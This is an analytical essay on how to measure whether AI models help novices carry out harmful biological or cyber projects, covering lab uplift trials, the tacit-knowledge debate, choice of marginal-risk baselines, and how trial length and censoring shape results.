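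The most detailed evidence on wrong advice in practical work comes from an eight-week laboratory trial by Active Site. By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, explains that it was unclear whether a novice could use such help. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to a group with language models or a group with only the internet. Overall success did not differ significantly between the groups.

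One explanation was that the novices lacked hands-on skill, so even good advice didn't help them. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, tested this explanation on one of the trial's tasks. Before starting the lab work, participants had to pick the right DNA fragments from a bank of 17 and choose a suitable way of joining them. Both choices need only a computer, so a language model should have been able to help.

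Of the 77 people in the group with models, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, because the right fragments were among those they asked for. Only 12 succeeded, which looked like a failure of practical skill, but many of the 56 had requested several fragments, and their laboratory notebooks showed that they often used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and four more used the right fragments with the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded. The original count implied a success rate at the bench of 21%, but the rate could be as high as 12 in 29, or 41%.

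If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished the task. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether the others would have failed anyway. Estimating lost uplift would also require recounting the internet group's notebooks in the same way. The result does show that bad advice can cause a project to fail weeks later, and that the failure can look like clumsiness in the final record.

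The SecureBio and RAND researchers also compared the mid-2025 models with models from 2026. They conclude that the older models made several consequential mistakes that the newer ones do not, and that the older models handled badly written prompts much worse. Novices write many such prompts, so a later trial could well show more uplift. However, the researchers compared only the models' advice, and better advice might not lead to better laboratory work.

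An interactive system can be updated during a long project, whereas a reader's copy of a book keeps its mistakes. Someone who got a wrong answer from a mid-2025 model could ask a 2026 model the same question and get a correct one, without having learned anything in between. The newer model might also refuse a question that the older one answered. CBS News reports that Anthropic's more recent models restrict a wide range of biological questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses. An evaluation of a single version would miss either change, and a longer project is likely to span more versions.

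### The dispute over tacit knowledge

*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people have but cannot fully put into words. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, traces the idea partly to Michael Polanyi, who argued that science depends on know-how passed on through practice and tradition as well as on explicit methods. If harmful biological work requires a lot of tacit knowledge, a chatbot may be no better than a protocol on paper, because both consist of words.

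Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, defends roughly this view in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, published in Georgetown University's journal of international affairs. She argues that a protocol contains only what its authors could express, and that anyone who uses it elsewhere has to adapt it to different equipment, supplies and expertise. She thinks a chatbot's corrections don't solve this problem, because a user without the relevant background cannot tell whether they are right. Some of the knowledge is spread across a team, and no single member has all of it. She also objects that most assessments consider only the first stage of a weapons programme, although the later stages require different skills and often fail.

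Her main evidence is the history of a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan. The plant received detailed protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon that another institute had designed, but still needed five years to produce it. The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only after a team from the original institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local conditions then took three more years.

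Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, give SecureBio's answer to this argument, which they associate with the 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, also by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. They say that “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. Manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. Following a procedure in order and recognising common failures take weeks to months, adapting a procedure takes months to years, and diagnosing a new kind of failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, and that many procedures tolerate some error. As evidence that ordinary people can acquire these skills, they cite the roughly 131,500 biology and biomedicine degrees that US institutions awarded in 2022, and the thousands of students, some still at school, who enter an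 annual bioengineering competition.

Neither body of evidence fits a lone novice with a chatbot very well. Students normally have teachers, equipment and a timetable, so their success shows that people can learn basic laboratory work with a lot of human help. The Soviet plant was a large organisation trying to manufacture a weapon, which differs from the simplest route Jia and colleagues have in mind. So part of the disagreement is about what an attacker would need to do, and no study of chatbots can settle that.

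On interaction, the Soviet case supports the sceptics less than it seems to. Written protocols failed and visiting colleagues succeeded, which suggests that the problem was relying on text alone. But the visitors could answer questions, watch the work and demonstrate it by hand, and the case doesn't show which of these mattered. A chatbot can answer questions and, with photographs, observe a little of the work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that long work side by side is essential, since experts may be unaware of what they are doing right. The 2025 paper *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* summarises the view of RAND's Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, who believe that most tacit knowledge breaks down into separate capabilities that a model can put into words.

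Brent and McKelvey also discuss a Norwegian extremist who built a bomb without scientific training. He relied heavily on online sources and, according to his notes, repeatedly troubleshot unexpected problems. His case seriously challenges the view that lack of training is a reliable barrier. It is also evidence that a persistent enough attacker can sometimes do without an interactive system.

The notebook analysis partly supports each side. Twelve of the 29 people with the right fragments and method succeeded at the bench, so some beginners could learn the hands-on skill within eight weeks. The other 17 failed, even though the task was fairly routine. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* mentions signs of modest help on tasks involving tacit knowledge, but the trial as a whole cannot show whether a model can replace years of experience. SecureBio staff contributed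 to the novice study, the notebook analysis and the reply to the sceptics, so these are not three independent judgments.

The effect of a missing skill on delayed harm depends heavily on how long the skill takes to learn. A skill that takes 12 weeks of practice mainly adds to the delay. If projects have a 3% chance of stopping each week, 69% would still be running after 12 weeks, but fewer than one in 2,000 would be after five years. A state programme can wait longer than a lone attacker because it is much less likely to give up in any given week.

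### How to separate interaction from information

If the group with a model does better than the group with only the internet, it may be because the model provided better information, or because participants could ask questions, report failures and get new answers. To tell these explanations apart, a trial needs a third group that receives the same information in a fixed text.

The long virology task in the study by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to this comparison. They gave both groups the key scientific paper at the start, so nobody had to find it. The group without models scored 0.582 and the group with models scored 0.534, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed most of the models' advantage, which would mean the gains on other tasks came largely from finding information. But this was one task with about 15 participants,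 the researchers had accidentally left a required section out of the instructions, and some models refused to help. The result is too weak to replace the proper comparison, though it is a reason to run it.

One way to test what interaction adds is to pair participants. One person uses the chatbot, and the researchers save the conversations. A second person working on the same task later receives all of them as a document. Both have the same text, but only the first can ask about their own problems. A further group could receive a well-organised handbook written by the same model, because another person's chat may be confusing to read, which would make fixed text look less useful than it is.

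Suppose 10% succeed with the internet alone, 18% with the text and 30% with the chatbot. Better information then accounts for 8 percentage points of the 20-point gain, and interaction for the other 12. If the text group also reached 30%, a book with the same content would be as dangerous as the chatbot over that period, and evaluators could reasonably concentrate on what the model writes. The result might differ by stage, with text being enough for planning and conversation helping more once problems arise.

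Researchers could also take the chatbot away from some participants after two weeks but let them keep their saved chats. If these participants did as well as those who kept access, then being able to ask new questions during the later work added little. If they fell behind mainly after setbacks, the most likely explanation would be that the chatbot had helped the others respond to theirs. In the clerk's case, researchers would close his account in March and see whether he still made any progress by June.

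Such trials would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 18% and 30% at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs nearly 200 people in each of its two groups. Active Site's whole trial had 153. Researchers could manage with fewer participants by recording each obstacle separately and randomly assigning the participant either a conversation or a fixed text for it. But what people learn from one conversation may help them with the next obstacle, so this design would tend to underestimate the effect of weeks of continuous use.

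## What would have happened without the AI, and at what date should that be judged?

All of these trials compare people who have a model with people who have some alternative, and the available alternatives depend on the date. When the clerk first asked for help in March, his alternatives may have been books and search engines. If another company had released an equally good free model in April, he could have switched to it for the rest of the project. The longer the lag, the more likely such an alternative is to appear before the harm occurs. To say what the first model contributed, an evaluator has to decide whether to count only the alternatives that existed on the day of the output or also those that appeared during the project.

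### Marginal risk

A model's contribution is usually called its *marginal risk*, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk under some baseline. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made this idea central to the debate about *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Kapoor and colleagues asked how much risk these models add compared with closed models, older technology such as web search, or another baseline. Under their framework, an analyst describes the threat and the existing risk and defences, then looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk. The analyst also considers how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies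 could still have been right about the danger, but they didn't show on their own that open models had increased it.

A finding about marginal risk can go out of date. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities. They assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing, according to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The 2024 judgment may have been correct at the time, but it is weak evidence about the risk from a model released today.

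Much of the recent disagreement is about whether the baseline should include other AI systems. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently mean the same one. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes the trade-off in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A fixed historical standard is consistent, but could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A moving standard avoids this but allows "risk creep". The Forum does not choose between them.

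Suppose each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by a tenth compared with the best model already available. No single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the chance is 2.6 times what it was. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparison with existing models a slippery slope for this reason, especially when developers release open weights. *Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post, points out that the number of developers matters too, since ten companies that each add 1% in a month together add about 10%. That holds only if their contributions add up, and ten nearly identical models might increase the risk hardly more than one would.

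### A project with two possible baselines

Suppose someone starts a harmful project on the day a developer releases a closed model. They would finish in month 6 with the model, or in month 18 with only books and search. In month 4, another developer releases an equally capable open-weight model. Someone without the closed model could switch to the open one then and finish six months later, in month 10.

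More generally, let B be the time the project takes with books and search, A the time it takes with the model, and g the month in which an equal alternative appears. The closed model then brings the harm forward by

min(B − A, g).

Here that is 4 months, the smaller of 12 and 4. If the evaluator leaves the open model out of the baseline, the answer is 12 months. The 12-month figure measures what the closed model adds to a world without capable AI, and the 4-month figure measures how much delay the model's developer could have achieved by withholding it while everyone else carried on.

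The formula assumes that the person makes no progress during the four months with books. If the person completes 4/18 of the work in that time, the rest takes about 4.7 months with the open model. The closed model then brings the harm forward by only 2.7 months.

The shorter figure also depends on the open model appearing in month 4 whatever the closed developer does. That may be false, because developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the closed model's release made the open model possible by month 4, the open model's availability then does not excuse the release. If the open model would have appeared only in month 10 without the closed one, the project would have ended in month 16, and the closed model brought the harm forward by 10 months.

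### How long until an equal alternative appears?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses an index of many benchmarks to compare open-weight and closed models. It estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. In October 2025 it estimated a gap of three months. The current figure matches the example only for a person who starts on the day the closed model is released. Someone who starts three months later would wait about one month for a comparable open-weight model.

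The gap also depends on the field. On cyber tasks, AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's summary page, *Open-weight models*, gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. We can't infer the gap in biology from these estimates. Even the general estimate may be too short. *How far behind are open models*, another forum post, compares public with private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

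Before a release, a developer should work with a range of dates. If it thinks there is a 50% chance of an equal open model in month 4, a 30% chance of one in month 8, and a 20% chance of none within the year, the closed model would bring the harm in the example forward by 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 12 = 6.8 months on average. After the attack, an investigator can replace these guesses with the date an open model actually appeared, but still has to guess when one would have appeared if the closed model had never existed.

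### What is it worth to bring a harm forward?

If the same harm would have occurred four months later, bringing it forward seems to matter much less than causing harm that would never have occurred. Without the AI, the hospital would have had four more months of normal work and different patients would have suffered, but the total damage would have been about the same. The AI usually makes more difference than this, because some people expected to finish later without it would never have finished, and defences may improve in the meantime.

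The weekly chance of stopping roughly indicates how many people would not have finished. Suppose again that 3% of projects stop each week, and 100 people each start a project.

| Available help | Project ends | Projects completed | Months saved by the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Month 6 | 45 | – |
| Books and search, then an open model from month 4 | Month 10 | 27 | 4 |
| Books and search only | Month 18 | 9 | 12 |

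Compared with a world where the open model appears, the closed model brings 27 completed projects forward by four months and adds 18 that would otherwise have stopped. Compared with books and search alone, the closed model brings 9 projects forward by a year and adds 36. The added projects count in full under either baseline.

A project that the model merely brings forward should also count in full if a defence, such as a patch or a vaccine, would have arrived between the earlier date and the later one. If the hospital would have installed a patch in month 8, an attack in month 6 causes damage that an attack in month 10 could not have caused. Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to anticipate such changes in defence, and analysts can do this by assigning them a probability. If the hospital's weakness is still open in month 6 and has a 5% chance of being closed each month, the chance that it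 has been closed is 19% by month 10 and 46% by month 18. About five of the 27 projects brought forward by four months would therefore have failed if they had ended later. Adding these to the 18 gives 23 attacks out of 45 that would not have succeeded without the closed model. With books and search as the baseline, the total is 40.

Sometimes a very short head start is enough to cause harm. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. An attacker who is a month late will find most of the affected computers protected.

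AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, using the most capable closed systems before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. This gap is a benefit as long as the closed model's safeguards hold, but if they fail, a longer gap gives the attacker a longer head start. The attacker may also be able to attack more than once, so four extra months could lead to additional attacks as well as earlier ones.

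### When two sources would each have been enough

Suppose 10 of 100 attackers succeed without AI, 30 succeed with either model A or model B, and having both helps no more than having one. If only A's developer withdraws its model, the attackers use B and 30 still succeed. The same happens if only B's developer withdraws. Each company can truthfully say that its own model makes no difference, but if both withdrew, 20 fewer attacks would succeed.

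Philosophers call an outcome with several sufficient causes *overdetermined*. Zero is the correct estimate of what one company could prevent by acting alone, but it is a bad estimate of the models' combined effect, and it leaves nobody with a reason to act. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies take account of the systems they expect from competitors, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Measuring each model against a pre-AI baseline avoids the zeros, but adding up the results gives 40 attacks when the true increase is 20. An evaluator should therefore first estimate the increase for the group of models, then divide it if anybody needs a figure for each company. If the two models are interchangeable, assigning 10 attacks to each company is a reasonable convention.

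But they rarely are. Model B may need expensive hardware, or the attacker may never have heard of it. If all 100 attackers use A and 20 of them would not have switched to B, withdrawing A prevents four attacks. If the clerk did use A, an incident record should name A, because B's availability is relevant only to whether the attack would have happened anyway.

Companies already make comparisons of this kind. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that the safety frameworks of at least six companies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Some of the frameworks allowed a company to relax its safeguards if a competitor had released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept lower safety because a competitor had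 caused more deaths. They also doubt that companies can judge each other's models well enough to apply such a rule. Even a correct comparison, they add, does not guarantee that total risk stays the same, because a second model may reach more people, and someone may combine two models to do what neither could do alone.

### What practitioners say about control groups

People who run uplift trials struggle with the same problem. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. The 16 studies discussed in the interviews had a median of 110 participants, and seven dealt at least partly with misuse. Some control groups had basic internet search or other tools without AI, while others had human experts or alternative software. One interviewee gave the example of coding assistant trials, in which the control groups already had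 programs that completed lines of code. The measured effect is always relative to some earlier technology, and readers can misunderstand it if the researchers don't say which.

Paskov and colleagues distinguish the *control condition*, which is what the comparison group has during a study, from the *baseline* that people later use to interpret the result. A sound trial can still mislead when the two differ. If a trial in early 2025 compared a model with internet search, its estimate remains valid, but by late 2026 a real attacker's alternatives include much better open models. One interviewee said that even repeating a study with the same people six months later would give a different result, because they would have become more familiar with language models. The interviewee called the danger a "boiling frog" problem, in which the reference point moves so gradually that nobody notices a large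 change in absolute capability. Ziosi and colleagues use the same image for risk across the whole industry.

The control condition can also change during a study. Participants in an internet-only group can open a chatbot in another window, whereas participants in a drug trial usually cannot get the drug elsewhere. The model given to the other group can change too. A researcher planning a three-month cybersecurity study noticed that a model refused more requests after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available. The practitioners suggested monitoring the control group, obtaining fixed versions of models, and agreeing on standard comparison conditions for common settings.

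The interviews show which problems practitioners notice, but they can't be used to measure how much those problems distort results. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people, and only one of the 16 who took part worked at an AI company. Still, the gap between 4 and 12 months in the worked example suggests the choice of baseline can matter more than many of the statistical details researchers report.

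Long trials could include both baselines. One control group would have only books and search throughout, while another could use anything that becomes publicly available, such as an open-weight model released in month 4. Comparing the two would show how much the alternatives improved during the trial. Adding a third group would make the trial more expensive, because it would need as many participants as each of the others.

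### Was the information public anyway?

Developers sometimes argue that a model cannot have contributed to a harm if everything it told the user was already public. Some statutes exempt such information as well. The argument goes:

1. The model gave the user only public information.
2. The user could therefore have obtained the same information without the model.
3. If so, the harm would have happened anyway.
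4. So the model made no difference.

The third step is the weak one. It moves from "could have obtained" to "would have obtained and used in time", which requires evidence about what people would do, and finding the same facts on a website doesn't provide that evidence. In the worked example, every fact the person needs may be in the books from the start, but the project still takes 18 months with books and 6 with the model, because finding the right passages and putting them together takes time. If most projects stop before month 18, the model has caused attacks without revealing anything secret.

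In the novice study by Zhang and colleagues, people with only the internet did much worse overall than those with a model, although some of the material they needed was presumably public. The exception was a virology task for which both groups received the key paper. This weakly suggests that public information can remove a model's advantage once somebody gives the user the right document.

The argument is much stronger when the information is easy to find and use. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of an open model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia. They also cite two early studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to information relevant to biological attacks, and suggest that information may not be the main obstacle. If that is true of a particular project, repeating facts shouldn't count as uplift. But even if the facts are public, the model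 could still help with another obstacle, for instance by responding to mistakes during the work.

The date matters here too. A fact published in month 9 was not available to somebody who used it in month 3. If a website copied its instructions from a chatbot after the model's release, finding them online doesn't show that people would have had them without AI.

### How to state the comparison

An evaluator should report each result against a fixed pre-AI baseline and against the alternatives available at a stated date. The fixed baseline makes gradual increases visible, and the dated one shows what withholding this particular model could prevent. For the fixed baseline, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates every quantity in a risk scenario as it would be without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgment. These sources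 will become less reliable as fewer recent attacks come from people without access to AI. Evaluators should therefore keep the list of pre-AI tools fixed but update their estimates of defences.

The evaluator should report the absolute change in risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. For delayed harm, the evaluator should also report the change in the expected date of the harm and the chance that a defence arrives in between.

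To make a usable statement in the worked example, the developer would name the closed model and its version, give the project's start date, and list the books, search tools and other models in each comparison. The developer would then report that the model saves 12 months compared with books and search, and 4 months if an equal open-weight model appears in month 4. They should also explain why they expect one by then, for example by citing Epoch AI's estimate, and say whether that estimate covers the relevant field. If no such model has appeared by the end of month 4, the 4-month figure is too low, and the developer should recalculate it before using it to justify weaker safeguards.

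## What does a trial of fixed length miss?

After choosing a baseline, an evaluator has to decide how long to watch each group. In the worked example, the project took 6 months with the closed model and 18 months with books and search. An eight-week trial would have recorded no finished projects in either group, and a reader could have concluded that the model made no difference.

Active Site's laboratory trial lasted eight weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest of its type. The trial is good evidence of what novices could do in a laboratory with mid-2025 models, but its results depend heavily on when it ended.

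### Eight weeks in a laboratory

From late June to late August 2025, the trial's 153 novices came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The 76 people in the internet group could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone first had a four-hour lesson on working with language models. A firewall then blocked the internet group's access to such models, and only four of its members reported occasionally using AI tools.

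The five tasks were handling small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The main outcome was success at a core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, chose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could repeat a task as often as they liked. The trial left out parts of the misuse chain. The researchers had already equipped the laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into a single project.

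Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Two more successes among the people with models would have given that group the higher rate.

The trial was too small for such a rare outcome. When planning it, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of participants would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. Given the success rate they saw in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They suggest that future studies may need larger pilots or more time for participants to finish.

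People with models did better on four of the five separate tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, although this could be due to chance (P = 0.059). Among people who met the attendance requirement, normally 35 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63% (P = 0.025). But leaving out the others makes the comparison less fully randomized, since having a model may affect who keeps coming.

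Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into smaller steps. The group with models had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps, while Active Site counts 16 of 17 in its own summary. The results for different steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who starts a task is more likely to reach all its later steps.

The exception was the last step of assembling DNA. The group with models was ahead at every earlier step of that task, but only 16% completed the last one, compared with 18% of the other group. Participants with models also sent in their first requests for materials sooner, but asked for the right materials at about the same rate as the others. An evaluator who ended the trial at the first request would have reported an advantage that later disappeared, so a short trial can overstate uplift as well as miss it.

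Between weeks 2 and 8 of the trial, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

### Unfinished projects

When the trial ended on 22 August, 144 of the 153 participants had not completed the core sequence. Some might have completed it a week later and others never. Statisticians use the term *censoring* when observation ends before the outcome has occurred. An eight-week study that began with the clerk's first chat in early March would also end too soon, around the beginning of May and about six weeks before the attack, and the researchers would list him as not finishing.

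Censoring also happens when people leave a study early. In the trial, 25 people left or missed too many sessions, 12 from the internet group and 13 from the group with models. For the main outcome, Hong and colleagues counted them as failures. When they analysed how long people took, they treated departures as censoring and drew *Kaplan–Meier curves*, which estimate the share of people who have or have not finished at each point in time. The share that has not finished is

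S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one factor for each time at which somebody finishes. Here d is the number who finish at that time and n is the number still under observation just before it.

Suppose ten people start a task. Two finish in week 2, two leave in week 4, and three of the remaining six finish in week 6. Then S = (1 − 2/10) × (1 − 3/6) = 0.4, so an estimated 60% would have finished by week 6 if nobody had left. Counting the two who left as failures gives 50%.

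This method assumes that the people who leave would have done as well as those who stay, which is doubtful if they leave because they are struggling. In a study of misuse, it also matters why they leave. Real attackers give up too, so an evaluator worried about lone amateurs should count a participant who gives up as a failure. A participant who leaves for a summer job is different, because the job has nothing to do with how an attacker would behave. If the concern is an organised group that rarely gives up, the Kaplan–Meier estimate may be more useful in both cases. Researchers should therefore record why participants leave.

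For growing cells, the curves show that half of the people with models had succeeded by day 31, and half of those without by day 45. The core sequence has no such median because far fewer than half of the people completed it, but the *restricted mean survival time* can still be calculated. This is the average time people spend without the outcome within the observation window, and it equals the area under the curve S(t) up to the end of the window. If one person finishes on day 20, another finishes on day 40 and a third is still working when a 53-day window closes, the restricted mean is (20 + 40 + 53)/3, or about 37.7 days.

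In the cell task, the restricted mean was 39.3 days without models and 33.3 days with them. Hong and colleagues describe this as reaching success about six days earlier (95% interval 1 to 11 days), but it does not mean that successful participants were six days faster. If we ignore departures, the published figures imply that those who succeeded took about 28 days on average without models and 24 with them. The rest of the six-day difference arises because a larger share of people succeeded with models.

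This is the trial's best evidence of uplift, but the researchers made several comparisons and did not correct for the number. The P value was 0.02. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a value below 0.005 before researchers claim a new causal effect.

In the core sequence, the restricted mean times to finish were 51.9 days without models and 52.0 days with them, out of a possible 53.0. They could hardly have differed, because only nine people finished. Even if everyone else in the group with models had been about to finish in week 9, neither figure would have changed.

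Many participants also had much less than eight weeks for the later tasks. The researchers released the RNA task about 23 days before the end. They released the virus task about 39 days before the end, but nobody could attempt it before succeeding at the cell task. Half of the internet group had still not grown the cells by day 45 of 53, which left them at most about eight days for the virus task, while half of the people with models had at least 22 days. The group with models did not complete the core sequence more often despite this head start, but a trial with a later end date would have been a fairer test of whether it mattered.

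### The same model in windows of different lengths

A simple calculation shows how much the window can change the apparent uplift. Suppose that people take 40 weeks on average to finish a harmful project without AI and 20 weeks with it, and that everyone keeps going. Suppose also that completion times are exponential, which means that someone who hasn't finished yet has the same chance of finishing in any given week. If m is the average time, the share who have finished by week t is

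F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/m).

| Week in which the trial ends | Finished without AI | Finished with AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 2.0 | 5 points |
| 8 | 18% | 33% | 1.8 | 15 points |
| 28 | 50% | 75% | 1.5 | 25 points |
| 52 | 73% | 93% | 1.3 | 20 points |
| 104 | 93% | 99% | 1.1 | 7 points |

The model is equally helpful in every row, but the last two columns behave differently. Let x be e^(−t/40), the share of people without AI who have not finished after t weeks. The share with AI who have not finished is e^(−t/20), or x², so the shares that have finished are 1 − x without AI and 1 − x² with it. The ratio of the second to the first is 1 + x, which starts near 2 and falls towards 1 over time. The difference is x − x², which is greatest when x is one half, at 40 × ln 2, or about 27.7 weeks.

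Two evaluators could therefore disagree about the same model. One who runs an eight-week trial would report that AI multiplies success by 1.8, while one who runs a year-long trial would report a ratio of 1.3. But AI adds more successes in the year-long trial, 20 per 100 people compared with 15, and each additional success adds to expected harm.

The length of the trial also affects the chance of detecting a difference. With 75 people in each group and a one-sided test at the 5% level, about the size and type of the Active Site trial, researchers would have about a two in three chance of detecting the difference at week 8 and a better than nine in ten chance at week 28.

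Restricted means depend even more on the window. In this example, AI saves 20 weeks on average. At week 8, however, the restricted means are 7.3 weeks without AI and 6.6 weeks with it, an apparent saving of less than five days. At week 52, the apparent saving is 10.6 weeks. A short trial can therefore show a small saving even when the saving over the whole project is very large.

In reality, not everyone finishes. If each unfinished project has a 3% chance of being abandoned each week, as assumed earlier, about 45% are eventually completed without AI and 62% with it. The difference then levels off at 17 percentage points instead of shrinking to zero.

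Exponential times are also unrealistic because they allow a few people to finish on the first day. Many projects have a minimum length because people must wait for a delivery, for something to grow or for an opportunity. If a task needs at least 10 weeks with or without AI, both groups have a success rate of zero at week 8, no matter how many people take part. Suppose the averages are still 40 and 20 weeks, so that after the minimum people need another 30 weeks on average without AI and 10 with it. By week 26, 41% have finished without AI and 80% with it. A trial with no successes in either group may therefore provide no evidence about uplift, and an evaluator should check that at least a skilled person could have finished in time before relying on such a result.

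### Attempts as well as weeks

The number of attempts people get in a trial can matter as much as the number of weeks it lasts. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make common laboratory bacteria produce a harmless protein. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's model o1. The task took about three days, and anyone who failed could try again.

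On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, four people with o1 had finished, compared with three without it, so the ratio had fallen from 3 to 1.3. A final laboratory test found the intended protein in samples from three people with o1 and two without it.

These numbers are far too small to establish an effect. Even if o1 made no difference, a lead at least as large as the one after the first attempt would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also advised people who got stuck, so the second attempt partly measured the experts' help. The Los Alamos researchers present the study as a test of methods and say it lacked the statistical power to find a significant difference.

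They also concluded that the task was too easy to separate the groups, and they suggest adding obstacles such as a time limit. This would separate the groups, but it could make the result misleading. In the exponential example, ending the trial early enough can bring the ratio close to 2. A time limit should be based on an assumption about how long a particular kind of attacker has, not on a wish to see a difference.

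The Los Alamos researchers propose a rule of thumb for the number of participants, based on how persistent an attacker is. If a dedicated attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, their rule puts at least 100 people in the group with AI. Persistence matters, but it seems more relevant to how many attempts each participant gets, because someone with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure would make 100 attempts on average if none succeeded.

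Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that after a failure the person gives up with probability q. The chance of eventual success is then

P = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)).

Suppose AI raises p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, from 5% to 10%. In a trial that gives everyone two attempts, 10% succeed without AI and 19% with it, so AI nearly doubles success. If attackers instead keep trying, with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, 84% eventually succeed without AI and 92% with it. If they have a 50% chance of giving up after each failure, the figures are 10% and 18%, close to those in the trial. A two-attempt trial is therefore a reasonable model of easily discouraged attackers but a poor model of persistent ones.

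### The price of a longer trial

A longer window can be much more informative, but running trials for half a year would require far more laboratory time. The Active Site trial offered its participants almost 24,000 hours in total, and running it for 28 weeks at the same pace would take more than 83,000. Developers also release new models faster than anyone could complete such trials.

A longer trial would also lose more participants. About 16% left or missed too many sessions within eight weeks. At the same rate, 46% would be gone by week 28, leaving about 41 people in each group. In the exponential example, a comparison of only those who remained would still have roughly a 75% chance of detecting the difference at week 28, up from 60% at week 8. But the result would depend much more on the assumption that those who left were like those who stayed.

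The models can also change during a trial. In the Active Site trial, participants gained access to ChatGPT-5 for the last 12 sessions and to Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. A newer model, practice, or both might have helped a participant get past an obstacle in August, so the trial's result does not measure the effect of any one model. If researchers allow upgrades, they should record which version each participant used and when, so that others can at least compare the groups before and after each release.

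A long trial can also include little working time. The 39 sessions added up to 156 hours, less than four weeks of full-time work, and participants were not allowed to study the tasks at home. A determined attacker could work the same hours in a month. For a task that mainly requires reading and practice, a more intensive trial could therefore replace a longer one. But it would not shorten the several days that some cells need to grow, or show whether people are still motivated after half a year.

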